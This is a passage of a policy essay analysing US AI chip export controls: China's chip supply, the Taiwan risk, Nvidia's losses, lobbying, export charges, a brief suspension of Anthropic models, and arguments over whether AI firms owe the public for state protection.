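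Feith offers several explanations for Beijing's refusal. Some officials may want to force labs to use Huawei's chips. Others may be holding out for permission to buy Blackwells, or may know that Chinese companies already get better chips by smuggling or renting them. All of these explanations are consistent with strong Chinese demand that the government is willing to leave partly unmet.

Lutnick's plan to make China dependent on American technology cannot work if the Chinese government decides how dependent its companies may become.

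### What Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers can supply

Nvidia had at least 90% of the Chinese AI chip market before 2023. Chan cites figures from the market research firm IDC that put Chinese suppliers' share at nearly 41% in 2025, with Huawei supplying about half of that. Jensen Huang said in October 2025 that Nvidia's share had fallen from 95% to zero, but he was referring to new sales of advanced chips at the time, while IDC's figures cover the whole year.

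Controls and import bans have made the Chinese market much smaller than it would otherwise be, so a large share of it can still amount to few powerful chips. Huawei expects to make 750,000 of its Ascend 950PR chips in 2026, and the Chinese chipmaker Cambricon plans to make 500,000 of its own chips. Feith reports that the 950PR still lags Nvidia's H100 from 2022, and that Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best. At that ratio, 750,000 Huawei chips have the computing power of 94,000 to 150,000 of Nvidia's leading chips.

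Other estimates of Huawei's output are similar. The Institute for Progress (IFP), another Washington think tank, expects Huawei to make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026, about 1–2% of the 6.89 million it expects from American companies. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) compares Huawei with Nvidia alone and estimates that Nvidia will produce roughly 25 times as much computing power this year.

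Huawei is improving. It links hundreds of weak chips into one system, and it has made the Ascend 950 series easier to use for programmers trained on Nvidia's software. Jin (2026) reports in *Следующее поколение DeepSeek будут обучать на китайских ускорителях Huawei Ascend* that DeepSeek plans to train its next major model, V5, on the Ascend 950. If DeepSeek succeeds, Chinese labs will have good evidence that they can train a leading model without American hardware.

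Quantity is a harder problem. In September 2026 Huawei put off selling its AI chips abroad because it could not meet demand in China (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*). Its factories also lack high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI estimates that without foreign memory, Huawei's output could fall from just under 4% of Nvidia's to around 1% by 2028, mostly because Nvidia's would grow faster. The Chinese memory maker CXMT could supply the missing memory, which is one reason the alleged leak of Samsung's process to CXMT matters.

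Chinese chips probably won't close the gap before about 2028, although they could support a few large projects if the government concentrated them. Forecasts beyond that date depend on whether China learns to make the machines its chip factories need.

### Controls on chips and controls on machines

The United States restricts both finished AI chips and the equipment for making them, and the evidence for the equipment controls is considerably stronger.

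AI Frontiers compares what happened under the controls with what probably would have happened without them. China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, was due to get its first extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machine from ASML in 2019, until American pressure stopped the sale. SMIC would probably have bought many more, with generous state support, and become the world's second-largest maker of advanced AI chips after TSMC. Instead, it has had to print fine circuits with older machines, exposing each layer several times, which produces more faulty chips and raises the cost of the good ones. Lutnick told Congress that Huawei would make only 200,000 AI chips in 2025. Until 2024, Huawei's largest source of AI chips was a shell company that had illegally obtained over two million from TSMC.

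AI Frontiers concludes that the ban on finished chips had not seriously slowed improvements in Chinese models by July 2025, though it may have made the models harder to serve to many users. DeepSeek, for instance, had to restrict access to its service after demand surged. Moonshot's shortages a year later are consistent with this, but the company's warning about slower releases suggests that training may now be hindered too.

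The two kinds of control also affect each other, as the four possible combinations show.

| | Block sales of AI chips | Allow sales of AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| **Block chipmaking machines** | China is short of chips until it can build its own machines | China has plenty of chips, but the United States can cut off the supply |
| **Allow chipmaking machines** | China is short of chips until its new factories open | China has plenty of chips and soon makes its own |

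Feith wants to block both the chips and the machines that make them. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, wants to block the machines and sell the chips. Hardly anyone who thinks AI matters for security would sell the machines and block the chips, yet American policy has drifted toward that through poor enforcement. China still buys enormous amounts of equipment from Japan and the Netherlands, and from American companies that export from plants abroad. In *AI Promise and Chip Precariousness* (February 2025), Thompson called the equipment controls "mostly a failure" because of such loopholes. AI Frontiers judges them a success because the ban on EUV machines has held. Both can be right, since the EUV ban stops China from making the most advanced chips efficiently, while the other machines let it make more of the second-best ones.

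### Do the controls speed up China's own industry?

China announced plans to lead the world in semiconductors in 2014, long before the controls. But Chan argues that American restrictions since 2019 accelerated the effort and led Beijing to pursue self-sufficiency across the whole supply chain. In its latest five-year plan, Beijing promises "extraordinary measures". SMIC is testing an older-generation lithography machine made in China, and a laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype EUV machine, though commercial use is probably years away. Huawei and its partners aim to increase production of advanced wafers from 20,000 to 100,000 a year within two years.

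The objection is strongest on the subject of customers. Chinese internet companies used to buy Nvidia's chips because they were better, and no government programme could make those companies spend their time on Huawei's unfinished software. The controls gave Huawei demanding customers who find the faults in its products and pay for the next version. Scarcity also forced labs to become more efficient. According to the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), when DeepSeek trained on H800s, which had slower links between chips, its engineers set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to manage communication between chips.

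Phenomenal World argues that if DeepSeek succeeded without banned chips, American hardware was not essential, and if it succeeded with them, the controls did not work. This leaves out the possibility that controls cause delay. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, which Nvidia had been free to sell in China because of a gap in the 2022 rules. Its success shows that the early rules were badly designed, but is weaker evidence of what the company could do without any good American chips.

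Feith replies that China came to dominate solar panels, batteries, high-speed rail and drones without any comparable American controls, so Beijing would have tried to develop its own chips anyway. He is probably right about Beijing's intentions, but those examples cannot show how fast China would have developed chips without the controls, which is what Chan's argument is about.

A better reply is that Huawei's factories can't make enough chips for the customers it already has. More orders don't help a company that lacks the machines to fill them, so the IFP blames the shortage on equipment controls. The think tank also expects Beijing to reserve part of the market for Chinese chips whatever the United States sells, and the bans of 2025 support that view. For the next few years, then, chip controls probably slow China's AI labs more than they help its chipmakers. Over ten years, the extra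 money and experience those chipmakers gain could matter more. Anyone who expects AI to transform military power before 2030 therefore has good reason to support the controls, but for those who expect slow progress over decades, creating a permanent competitor is a reasonable worry.

### Retaliation, third countries and lost sales

China can apply pressure of its own. In October 2025 it announced sweeping export controls on rare earths, and Phenomenal World argues that such limits had already hindered American technology and defence production. This harms security as well as business. New American mines and refineries could replace some of the supply, but they take years to build, so the United States is most vulnerable while its chip controls are most effective.

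The controls also burden other countries. Malaysia's government has objected to conditions that would keep Chinese investors out, and Phenomenal World warns that poorer countries will end up dependent on whichever great power supplies their AI. For now, they have few alternatives to American chips. A 2025 AI Frontiers search for Huawei AI chips outside China found one announced deal, for 3,000 chips in Malaysia, which the Malaysian government later retracted. But Chinese labs also give away models that anyone can run, which could help China win these countries over. Chan notes that developers from Japan to Africa already build on these models. Resentment of American chip rules may therefore increase the use of Chinese models more than sales of Chinese chips.

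Opponents also argue that lost Chinese sales leave American chipmakers with less to spend on research. While chips are scarce, however, chipmakers can sell the chips barred from China to American or European customers, so they lose little revenue. The objection will be stronger when supply catches up with demand.

### Taiwan

The most serious objection is that the controls could make a war over Taiwan more likely. TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, mostly on an island that China claims as its own, and a war would probably destroy its factories. Thompson argues in four steps:

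1. China has a reason to leave Taiwan alone as long as its own economy needs TSMC's chips.
2. American controls keep Chinese companies from using TSMC for advanced chips, so China would lose less if the factories were destroyed.
3. The American AI industry depends on TSMC completely, so their destruction would hurt the United States more than before.
4. If AI gives the United States a decisive military advantage, China cannot afford to wait, because its position gets worse each year.

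He would therefore let Huawei order chips from TSMC and let Chinese companies buy Nvidia's best products, but cut off China's access to chipmaking equipment to keep it dependent on Taiwan. He admits that this would "unleash China in terms of AI". A year later he warned again that China might rationally choose to neutralise TSMC rather than accept permanent inferiority (TBPN Digest, *Ben Thompson*, 2026).

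The risk of war with China grows as the controls succeed. A six-month lead is unlikely to drive any government to war, but a lead that Beijing considered permanent and decisive might. Supporters of the controls who claim that AI will settle the balance of power cannot also assume that China will accept losing peacefully.

The claim that China no longer needs Taiwan is weaker. Epoch AI used records of what industries buy from one another to estimate that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to a disruption in chip supplies. China's factories put huge numbers of ordinary imported chips into phones, cars and appliances, and the AI controls do not restrict most of that trade. A war would also bring sanctions, a collapse in trade and the risk of defeat, all of which probably matter more to Beijing than access to AI chips.

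Thompson's remedy also has problems. Beijing has already limited purchases of American chips to avoid dependence, so offering more would not necessarily make China dependent. Chips also keep working for years after delivery. If China bought several million and then attacked Taiwan, it would still have them, while the United States would have lost its main source of new ones. Renting Chinese companies access to chips in other countries would preserve more leverage than selling them the chips, because the owners could cut off access on the first day of a war.

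No one can reliably estimate the chance of a war over Taiwan, let alone how much chip controls change it. Such a war might kill so many people that even a small increase in its likelihood could outweigh a lead of several months in AI. The most practical response is to reduce American dependence on Taiwan by building advanced chip factories elsewhere, which makes sense whether or not the controls stay. Until those factories can replace TSMC's, the United States has reason to avoid presenting the controls as an attempt to keep China permanently behind.

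## Which firms gain from the controls and which pay

Export controls shift money between companies, whether or not they make the United States safer. Nvidia, for example, has lost customers in China, while American AI labs may get chips sooner and face weaker competitors.

### Public good, subsidy, burden and rent

A public good, such as national defence, is something one person can use without leaving less for others, and that its provider cannot easily withhold from anyone. If the controls make a Chinese cyberattack on American hospitals less likely, every American hospital is safer, including those that pay no tax. A shorter wait for chips is a private benefit, because a server that goes to OpenAI cannot also go to Microsoft.

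Under World Trade Organization (WTO) rules, a subsidy is a financial contribution from a government that benefits the recipient, such as a grant, a cheap loan or a tax break. Export controls can make a product cheaper or easier to get at home without the government paying anyone. In 2001, a WTO panel in a dispute between Canada and the United States found that such restrictions were not a financial contribution. An American lab that gets chips sooner because of the controls therefore benefits without receiving a subsidy in this legal sense. The FBI's free help for Google in the Ding case comes closer to a subsidy, although any crime victim can ask the police for help.

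A regulatory burden is the money and time a firm loses by obeying a rule. For a chipmaker, it includes lost sales and the wages of lawyers and compliance staff. For a data centre in Malaysia, it is mainly the wait for a licence.

The term "protection rent" comes from Frederic Lane, a historian of medieval Venice, who wrote about the economics of protection in *Economic Consequences of Organized Violence* (1958). It is the extra profit that a merchant makes when a state protects him more cheaply than his rivals are able to get protection. Suppose two merchants sell pepper for 100 ducats a sack, and each spends 70 on buying and shipping it. One also pays 20 for tolls, bribes and armed guards. The other comes from a city with a strong navy and pays only 5. The first makes a profit of 10 ducats and the second makes 25, so the second merchant's protection rent is 15:

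protection rent = rival's protection cost − own protection cost

A Chinese lab that wants Nvidia's best chips may have to pay a smuggler's markup and risk losing the chips, while an American lab pays the normal price. If the smuggled chip costs $50,000 instead of $35,000, the American lab has a cost advantage of $15,000 per chip. Unlike in the case of Lane's merchants, the US government creates this advantage mostly by raising the rival's costs. The American lab profits from it only if the two labs compete for the same customers and the Chinese lab can't absorb the extra cost. A Chinese lab with state support, or one that gives its models away, may not raise its prices.

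### What Nvidia has lost

China's share of Nvidia's revenue has fallen by more than half since the controls began to tighten. The annual figures below come from Nvidia's *Segment Information*, and the figures for the latest half-year come from the quarterly report Nvidia (2026) filed in August.

| Period | Total revenue | Revenue from customers with headquarters in China | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
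| Year to January 2024 | $60.9 billion | $12.3 billion | 20% |
| Year to January 2025 | $130.5 billion | $25.0 billion | 19% |
| Year to January 2026 | $215.9 billion | $19.7 billion | 9% |
| Six months to July 2026 | $177.8 billion | $12.4 billion | 7% |

These figures do not show how many AI chips reached China. Nvidia counts revenue by the location of its direct customer's headquarters, and that customer may be a server builder that ships its machines elsewhere. The totals also include products Nvidia can sell in China without a licence, such as most gaming cards. In the quarter that ended in July 2026, revenue from customers based in China nearly doubled from a year earlier, to $7.9 billion. Yet Nvidia's shipments of data-centre chips to China brought in less than 1% of its data-centre revenue, or under $890 million.

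If China's share of Nvidia's revenue had stayed at 19% in the year to January 2026, and sales elsewhere had been the same, Nvidia's revenue would have been about $27 billion higher. That probably overstates the loss, given the American spending boom and the shortage of chips. Nvidia still reported supply constraints in August 2026. In November it forecast revenue of about $130 billion for the following quarter, assuming no sales of data-centre computing products to China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

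Nvidia has also written off chips it could not sell. In 2025 it took a $4.5 billion charge for the H20 as a direct result of the American licence requirement. That was less than two weeks of that year's operating income, which was $130.4 billion according to Nvidia's *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations*. Nvidia took another charge of $0.4 billion, for the H200, in the first half of its 2027 fiscal year. American controls are only part of the reason for that loss, because the United States had licensed some H200 sales by then and Nvidia says that the Chinese government restricted them.

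Nvidia's larger complaint is that its exclusion from China has helped competitors build bigger communities of developers, who could then help them compete worldwide. It also says that some customers outside China have started designing their products without American chips so that they can sell them anywhere without worrying about licences.

Complying with the US controls has also caused Nvidia legal trouble in China. In September 2025 China's antitrust regulators preliminarily found that Nvidia had discriminated against Chinese customers by offering them weaker chips, which it did to comply with the controls. They said this broke the conditions on which China had approved Nvidia's purchase of Mellanox, a maker of networking equipment.

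Nvidia makes most of these arguments in the risk section of its filing. Companies have a legal reason to list every plausible harm there, because investors may sue over one they left out. The warnings are therefore better evidence of what might go wrong than of what the controls have already cost.

Nvidia also gains when American AI labs succeed, because it has invested in labs that use its chips. By July 2026 it held $99 billion in equity investments. Its equity holdings gained $23.7 billion in six months, more than five times the H20 charge. Nobody can say how much of that gain, if any, came from the controls, but a shareholder in American labs benefits if their Chinese rivals are short of chips.

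### What American labs and cloud firms gain

Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions in July 2026, which is the clearest sign that American labs may gain customers from the controls. Some of the people it turned away presumably subscribed to an American service, though others may have chosen another Chinese one.

American labs may also find chips easier to get. If the controls cut China's share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 10%, everyone else's share rises from 80% to 90%, an increase of an eighth. An individual lab would notice less of a difference, because its American competitors share the extra supply and cloud firms that own the chips may keep part of the benefit by charging high rents. The controls therefore help American labs much more against Chinese labs than against each other.

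American cloud firms gain most clearly from exemptions, such as the one from the new licence requirement for Malaysia and four other countries. They can promise a customer in Johor a delivery date while a Malaysian competitor waits for a US licensing decision. But they may lose some Chinese customers because of the same November rule.

### What buyers in third countries pay

Suppose a Malaysian company has a finished building ready for 5,000 chips and waits three months for its licence. If it could have rented out each chip for $2 an hour, the delay costs it about $22 million in revenue, probably much more than the application costs. It may also permanently lose customers to a nearby American data centre.

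A licence can bring further difficulties. Nvidia reports that some licences have been temporary, or have come with burdensome conditions on how buyers install, maintain and use the chips. A lender may hesitate to finance a 15-year building if permission to run its computers could expire much sooner.

These buyers are a small part of the market in at least one country. Fortune (2025) reported that American customers accounted for 99% of the controlled data-centre computing revenue that Nvidia billed to Singapore in the quarter that ended in July 2025. If that is still the pattern, the exemption for American companies covers nearly all of this trade by value. The licence requirement then costs Nvidia little there and burdens only a few Singaporean and other foreign firms, which have no vote in American elections and little influence in Congress.

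### The GAIN AI Act

The GAIN AI Act would have gone further by requiring chipmakers to offer advanced chips to American customers before they could get permission to export them to China or another embargoed country. If a Chinese internet company had agreed to buy 10,000 chips, for example, an American cloud firm could have bought them instead. The Senate passed the act in October 2025 as part of the annual defence bill, according to *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness*, a critical analysis by the think tank CSIS.

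Supporters of the GAIN AI Act said it would keep American companies from having to "wait in line behind China's tech giants". Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argued in *Keep the GAIN AI Act in the NDAA* (2025) that China competes with American buyers for the same scarce hardware, including through grey markets. This is a good argument when both countries' chips come from the same production lines, but it does not apply to chips Nvidia has already made for China that few Americans want, such as its unsold H20s.

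A right of first refusal also harms the market for chips that Americans don't want. Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* mainly objects that foreign buyers would negotiate knowing they could lose any deal at the last minute. Some would not make an offer, and others would turn to a supplier that could guarantee delivery. CSIS adds that the Act applied even to older chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits. Nvidia objected that private American companies might be able to review and overturn the government's licensing decisions.

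The bill would also have made it easier for large American cloud firms to equip their data centres abroad, through a clause letting "trusted entities" export chips without a licence. Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic favoured the clause, according to investingLive's *Amazon, Microsoft back bill curbing Nvidia’s China chip exports* (2025).

Nvidia's lobbying kept the Act out of the final defence bill, but the January 2026 rule adopted part of the idea by requiring exporters to show that H200 sales to China will not delay American orders. This gives American buyers some protection without letting them take over a particular deal, so it avoids the worst of the problem Brookings described.

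### What companies asked for

Bloomberg Government's *AI Chip Export Limits on Nvidia Gain Support Before Senate Vote* (2025) described an escalating lobbying fight over the GAIN AI Act between Nvidia and some of its largest customers. Microsoft publicly backed the bill. Officials from Amazon's cloud business privately told Senate staff that they supported it too, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Reuters could not immediately verify (Reuters, republished in Ammon News as *Amazon, Microsoft Back Effort to Curb Nvidia's Exports to China*; The Decoder, *Tech giants push for priority chip access through new export restrictions*). Meta and Google took no position.

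In February 2025, Microsoft asked the Trump administration to drop the AI Diffusion Rule's limits on how many chips could go to countries outside the allied group, where it was building data centres. Later that year, it supported a bill that would mainly have restricted Nvidia's other customers. These positions are consistent with Microsoft wanting more chips for itself, but not with a general preference for looser or tighter controls.

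OpenAI also wanted wider access for friendly countries. In March 2025 it sent the White House a proposal for a three-tier system like the Diffusion Rule's, but with more countries in the top tier.

Anthropic has asked most consistently for tighter controls. In April 2025 it supported the Diffusion Rule and suggested lowering the number of chips that a buyer in a middle-tier country could get without a licence. It also warned about smuggling, citing cases in which smugglers had hidden chips in a fake pregnancy belly or packed them with live lobsters. Nvidia dismissed these as "tall tales". The Supermicro charges less than a year later suggest that Anthropic was right that smuggling was a problem.

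Lobbying shows what a company thinks will help it, or what it wants officials to believe, but a company can be wrong about its interests. Nvidia has warned for years that controls would harm its business, yet its revenue doubled in the year to October 2026. Nvidia could still be right in the long run if Huawei becomes a serious competitor. Silence is even harder to interpret, as with Google, which makes chips, rents them out and builds AI models. It may have stayed neutral because the bill would have helped one part of its business and hurt another.

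A firm can profit from the controls and still argue for them sincerely. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies that are majority-owned by Chinese companies, wherever they operate, and an executive said this would cost it revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. That is better evidence of conviction than a letter to Congress, because Anthropic had to give up sales. It does not prove that the controls are good policy, and Anthropic may still expect to gain more from weaker Chinese rivals than it lost.

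To measure the benefit directly, researchers would need to know how prices and delivery times changed when a control took effect, and how many customers switched from Chinese to American models. Chip buyers usually keep contract terms confidential, so lobbying records get more attention than they deserve.

### The 15% share of H20 sales

In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from certain chip sales to China in return for licences. For Nvidia, this covered sales of the H20. President Trump confirmed the arrangement that month, according to Daily Sabah's *AI bellwether Nvidia still rides strong but shares retreat*. Congress had not passed the payment as a tax, and Fortune reported later in August that officials had told Nvidia they expected the money but had issued no regulation requiring it.

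This informality may have been deliberate, because a formal charge would have faced two legal obstacles. The US Constitution provides that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." The Export Control Reform Act also forbids the government from charging a fee for processing a licence application.

The government could defend the 15% share as a voluntary agreement, but only weakly, because Nvidia could not legally make the sales without a licence that only the government could grant. The payment also does not look like a charge for a service, because it depends on the value of the sales. In 1998 the Supreme Court struck down a harbour charge on exports for the same fault, since the charge depended on the value of the cargo rather than on how much the exporter used the port.

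A better defence is that the constitutional ban may not apply to chips that never enter the United States. TSMC makes the H20 in Taiwan, and a chip shipped from there to China is subject to American export control law but has not literally been "exported from any State". The ban on licence fees has no such limit, so the government would still have to explain why a payment in return for a licence was not a fee.

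The amounts were small because Beijing discouraged companies from buying the H20. Nvidia earned about $60 million from its licensed H20 sales, according to its annual filing, so a 15% share would have been about $9 million. AMD reported about $390 million in Chinese sales of its MI308 chip in the last quarter of 2025, and 15% of that would be nearly $60 million. Both shares are calculated from the companies' sales, and the actual payments may differ.

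### The 25% charge on H200 chips

The government gave its charge on H200 sales a firmer legal basis by making it an import tariff. In January 2026 President Trump imposed a 25% tariff on certain advanced chips under section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets a president restrict imports that threaten national security. The tariff applies to H200s bound for China when they enter the United States for testing.

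The Constitution allows taxes on imports but not on exports. The tariff exempts chips for American data centres, so the H200s it covers are mainly those that will soon be re-exported. An opponent could therefore argue that it is really an export tax. That argument is stronger than it was for the H20, because the H200s do leave from an American state. It is also strange to use a law against dangerous imports to tax chips that enter the country only because the government requires it.

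Nvidia has little reason to bring such a case, although it is the obvious company to do so. The officials it would be suing also decide on its licences, and the tariff still leaves it a profit. Suppose an H200 sells for $30,000 and costs a quarter of that to make, about the average for Nvidia's products. A 25% tariff on the full price would take $7,500 and leave Nvidia $15,000 before other expenses. Nvidia says it has not been able to pass any of the tariff on to its customers.

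The tariff could raise much more than the 15% share did. Nvidia's Chinese sales of these chips were under $890 million in the quarter that ended in July 2026, so the tariff on them was at most about $220 million. That maximum is close to BIS's budget for all of fiscal 2026, though the actual revenue may be far lower. The money goes to the Treasury, so the tariff does not pay for more inspectors.

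Both charges give the government a financial reason to approve sales that it restricted on security grounds. A payment of $7,500 does not reduce any danger posed by an H200 in China, and if the chip is harmless, there is no security argument for requiring a licence. The charges make more sense when the government thinks the risk is small but real and wants the public to get part of the profit. Officials would then need to judge the risk before they considered the revenue.

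### When the controls fell on Anthropic

Export controls can restrict AI labs as well as benefit them. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The department had also used a letter for Nvidia's H20. The order to Anthropic applied to foreign nationals wherever they lived, including the company's own foreign employees (Sobhan 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

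Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers, including Americans. Its other models remained available. The government was worried that users might be able to make Fable 5 find flaws in software by using a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had not received detailed written support for the government's position, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*. The law firm describes the order as the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

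The order is hard to reconcile with BIS's long-standing view that renting a chip over a network is not an export, because someone who uses Claude over the internet does not receive the model's weights, just as a renter does not receive the chip. The government might have argued that some answers were controlled technology, such as answers explaining how to exploit a particular flaw. But that would have been a reason to restrict those answers, not every foreigner's access to the whole model.

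The restriction lasted 18 days. On June 26 the government let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to selected government organisations. Commerce Secretary Lutnick wrote that weeks of negotiations had brought "significant progress" and that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on security assessments of AI models. The Commerce Department withdrew the order on June 30 (Digital Policy Alert, *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*, 2026), and Anthropic announced that Fable 5 would return worldwide the next day.

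Anthropic had supported strict export controls for longer than any other leading lab, but that did not protect it. The government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. An American lab may gain customers when the government keeps chips from its Chinese rivals, but the department that does this can also take the lab's best product off the market in a day.

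## Whether protection is a public contribution for which AI firms owe something

The US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for 18 days, but it also helps Anthropic by keeping Nvidia's best chips from its Chinese rivals. Some writers and politicians think AI firms owe the public something for this kind of help. On their view, the protection is a public contribution, meaning something of value that a state supplies at public cost and that strengthens a private firm's position or increases its profits.

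### The argument in five premises

1. The state protects AI chips and the secrets behind them.
2. This protection benefits AI firms.
3. The firms rely on it, meaning that they would be materially worse off without it and could not replace it themselves at reasonable cost.
4. The public bears the cost.
5. A firm that relies on a benefit of this kind owes the public something in return.

Nobody seems to have published all five premises together, so this version is a reconstruction from authors who each defend part of it. Kalash (2026) comes closest in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, which treats public participation in AI as a bargain. If firms benefit from public computing power, defence contracts, chip access or regulatory support, he argues, "society should receive something in return." He does not discuss theft law or the defence of Taiwan.

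In *The Technological Republic, in brief*, Alex Karp and Nicholas Zamiska argue that American technology companies have a "moral debt" to the United States, because they could not have succeeded without it, and that their engineers must help defend the country. The premise about protection is clearer in Wink's review, *The Technological Republic by Alex Karp*, which summarises the book's view that the American military quietly secured the peace in which Silicon Valley grew. Karp is the chief executive of Palantir, and Zamiska is its head of corporate affairs. Palantir's online post of the text had 32 million views within days, Fortune (2026) reported. The company sells software to the armed forces, so it would gain if more engineers accepted this debt.

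The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* is the best source for the premise about reliance. It argues that AI companies alone cannot protect their most advanced models from foreign states, because they lack the government's legal powers and intelligence.

Donald Trump applied similar reasoning to Taiwan in July 2024, when, as a candidate, he demanded that it pay for American protection and implied that he might otherwise withdraw it (Fortune, 2024). He could also have asked American companies to pay, because they too rely on Taiwan's chips. Microsoft, Google and Amazon run their AI data centres on Nvidia chips made there, according to AllSides' *Donald Trump wants Taiwan to pay for U.S. protection* (2024).

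### What firms would lose without each protection

One way to test reliance is to imagine removing a protection and ask what each kind of firm would lose.

| Protection removed | AI lab | Cloud firm | Chipmaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft law | Loses legal control of its models; can replace part of the protection | Needs more guards and insurance; can replace most of it | Loses legal control of its designs; can replace part of it |
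| Export controls | Faces better-equipped Chinese rivals; cannot replace the controls | Loses a licensing advantage but gains Chinese customers | Gains Chinese customers |
| Security guarantee for Taiwan | Keeps its chips but may be unable to get more | Keeps its chips but may be unable to get more | May lose most of its products for years |

If Congress repealed every law against stealing chips and trade secrets, a cloud firm would cope best, because its servers are heavy and stand in a few guarded buildings. A chipmaker has to show its designs to thousands of engineers and to TSMC, and any of them could then legally sell a copy. It could divide each design among more teams, though that would slow the work. The buyer of a copy would still need a factory, and Nvidia might be a generation ahead by the time the copied chip went on sale.

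An AI lab is more exposed because a finished model is a computer file that a thief with enough chips could start using almost immediately. The Cipher Brief cites experts who think that commercial security products cannot currently protect an internet-connected system from a nation state. Theft law may not help the lab much against such an attack, since a hacker who works for a foreign intelligence service has little fear of an American court. The law mainly deters employees and domestic competitors. Against foreign states, the lab depends more on government counterintelligence warnings, which it can only partly buy elsewhere.

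If the government lifted export controls instead, Nvidia could sell China any chips that Beijing allowed in. Chipmakers therefore do not rely on the controls, although Nvidia's stakes in American labs might lose some value. Cloud firms would lose the advantage of their exemption from licensing in Malaysia and four other countries, since their competitors would no longer need licences either, but they could rent computing power freely to Chinese companies.

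An AI lab cannot stop Nvidia from selling chips to Moonshot, so to get the same effect as export controls it would have to buy the chips first. If the controls keep about a tenth of the world's AI computing power out of China, the lab would have to buy the equivalent of roughly 1.7 million H100s, which would cost about $60 billion at $35,000 each. No single lab could reasonably pay that much for protection, even though it would get to use the chips. It is harder to show that the lab would be materially worse off without the controls, because nobody has measured how much they add to its customer base or its lead.

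The last protection to remove is the informal American security guarantee for Taiwan. No treaty obliges the United States to defend the island, but it sells Taiwan weapons and deliberately leaves open whether American forces would fight. If it announced that they never would, TSMC's factories would keep running the next day, but a Chinese blockade or invasion would become more likely.

If the Taiwanese factories stopped, labs and cloud firms would still have their existing chips, which might rise in value. But AI computing power has been growing 3.3-fold a year, so after one year without new chips the world would have only about 30% of the computing power it would otherwise have had. Nvidia would lose most of what it sells. Samsung, Intel and TSMC's Arizona plant could make some of the missing chips, but would need years to replace the Taiwanese factories.

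All three kinds of firm therefore depend more on American military power in the Pacific than on export rules. But a firm can be unable to replace that guarantee and still gain only modestly from it. If the guarantee lowers the chance of losing the factories within ten years from 20% to 10%, and losing them would halve Nvidia's value, then it is worth about 5% of the company (10% × 50%). These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.

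### What the public pays

Enforcing the export controls costs the public very little. BIS's $235 million budget comes to about 70 cents per American, and Nvidia takes in that much in less than six hours. AI firms could easily repay the cost of enforcement if that were all they owed.

The controls also do larger indirect harm. American carmakers and their customers pay when China retaliates by restricting rare earths, and everyone bears any added risk of war. The Pacific fleet costs far more than BIS, but AI firms have added little to that cost, because the United States kept warships near Taiwan decades before anyone made AI chips there. A claim based on public spending would therefore be small, and only the firms' gains could justify a larger one.

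### When a benefit creates a debt

People receive many benefits without owing anything for them. If a homeowner paints her house, the value of the house next door may rise, but her neighbour does not owe her part of the cost.

In *Are There Any Natural Rights?* (1955), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart described a case in which benefits do create a duty. He argued that when people restrict their freedom by following common rules, they have a right to the same restraint from others who benefit. For example, if a village agrees to stop watering its lawns in a drought, a villager who waters at night takes advantage of everyone who saved water. John Rawls called this the duty of fair play in 1964. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he limited it to just arrangements and to people who voluntarily accept the benefits.

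Under Hart's principle of fair play, an AI lab would, oddly, owe part of its duty to Nvidia, because the companies that restrict themselves under export controls are largely chipmakers that give up sales. The principle also calls for similar restraint rather than payment. A lab that benefits because Nvidia has to refuse certain Chinese buyers should not sell those buyers the same capability. It should also guard its models, because Chinese developers could use stolen ones to get around the chip controls, as The Cipher Brief points out.

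In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick rejected the principle that people who benefit from a shared scheme owe a contribution to it. He imagined a neighbourhood that sets up a public address system, on which each resident spends one day a year entertaining the others with records and stories. You have enjoyed listening from your window, although nobody asked whether you wanted the system. Nozick argued that you do not have to give up your day when your turn comes, because people cannot give you things and then demand payment. Similarly, a start-up that buys chips from Taiwan never asked the US Navy to patrol there.

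Nozick's objection is much weaker when the firm asked for the protection. Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had "advocated for strong export controls on chips". In Nozick's example, a resident who had campaigned for the loudspeakers would have a poor excuse for skipping a turn. Amodei presents this advocacy as a defence of America's lead, sometimes against the company's short-term interest. That may well be true, but Anthropic still asked for the controls and accepts whatever benefit they bring. Nvidia lobbied against many of them, so its consent is much harder to show.

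George Klosko tried to answer Nozick without relying on consent. In *The Principle of Fairness and Political Obligation* (1992), he argued that people can owe a share of the cost of a benefit they never requested if the benefit is worth its cost, nearly everyone needs it for an acceptable life, and the scheme shares benefits and burdens fairly. His main example is national defence, which, unlike entertainment over a loudspeaker, is a necessity.

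His reply supports a duty to help pay for defence, which may include keeping the peace around Taiwan. But everyone in the country has that duty, and people normally meet it by paying taxes and obeying the law. The duty does not easily extend to paying for faster chip deliveries or weaker competitors, because a company can badly want those things without anyone needing them for an acceptable life.

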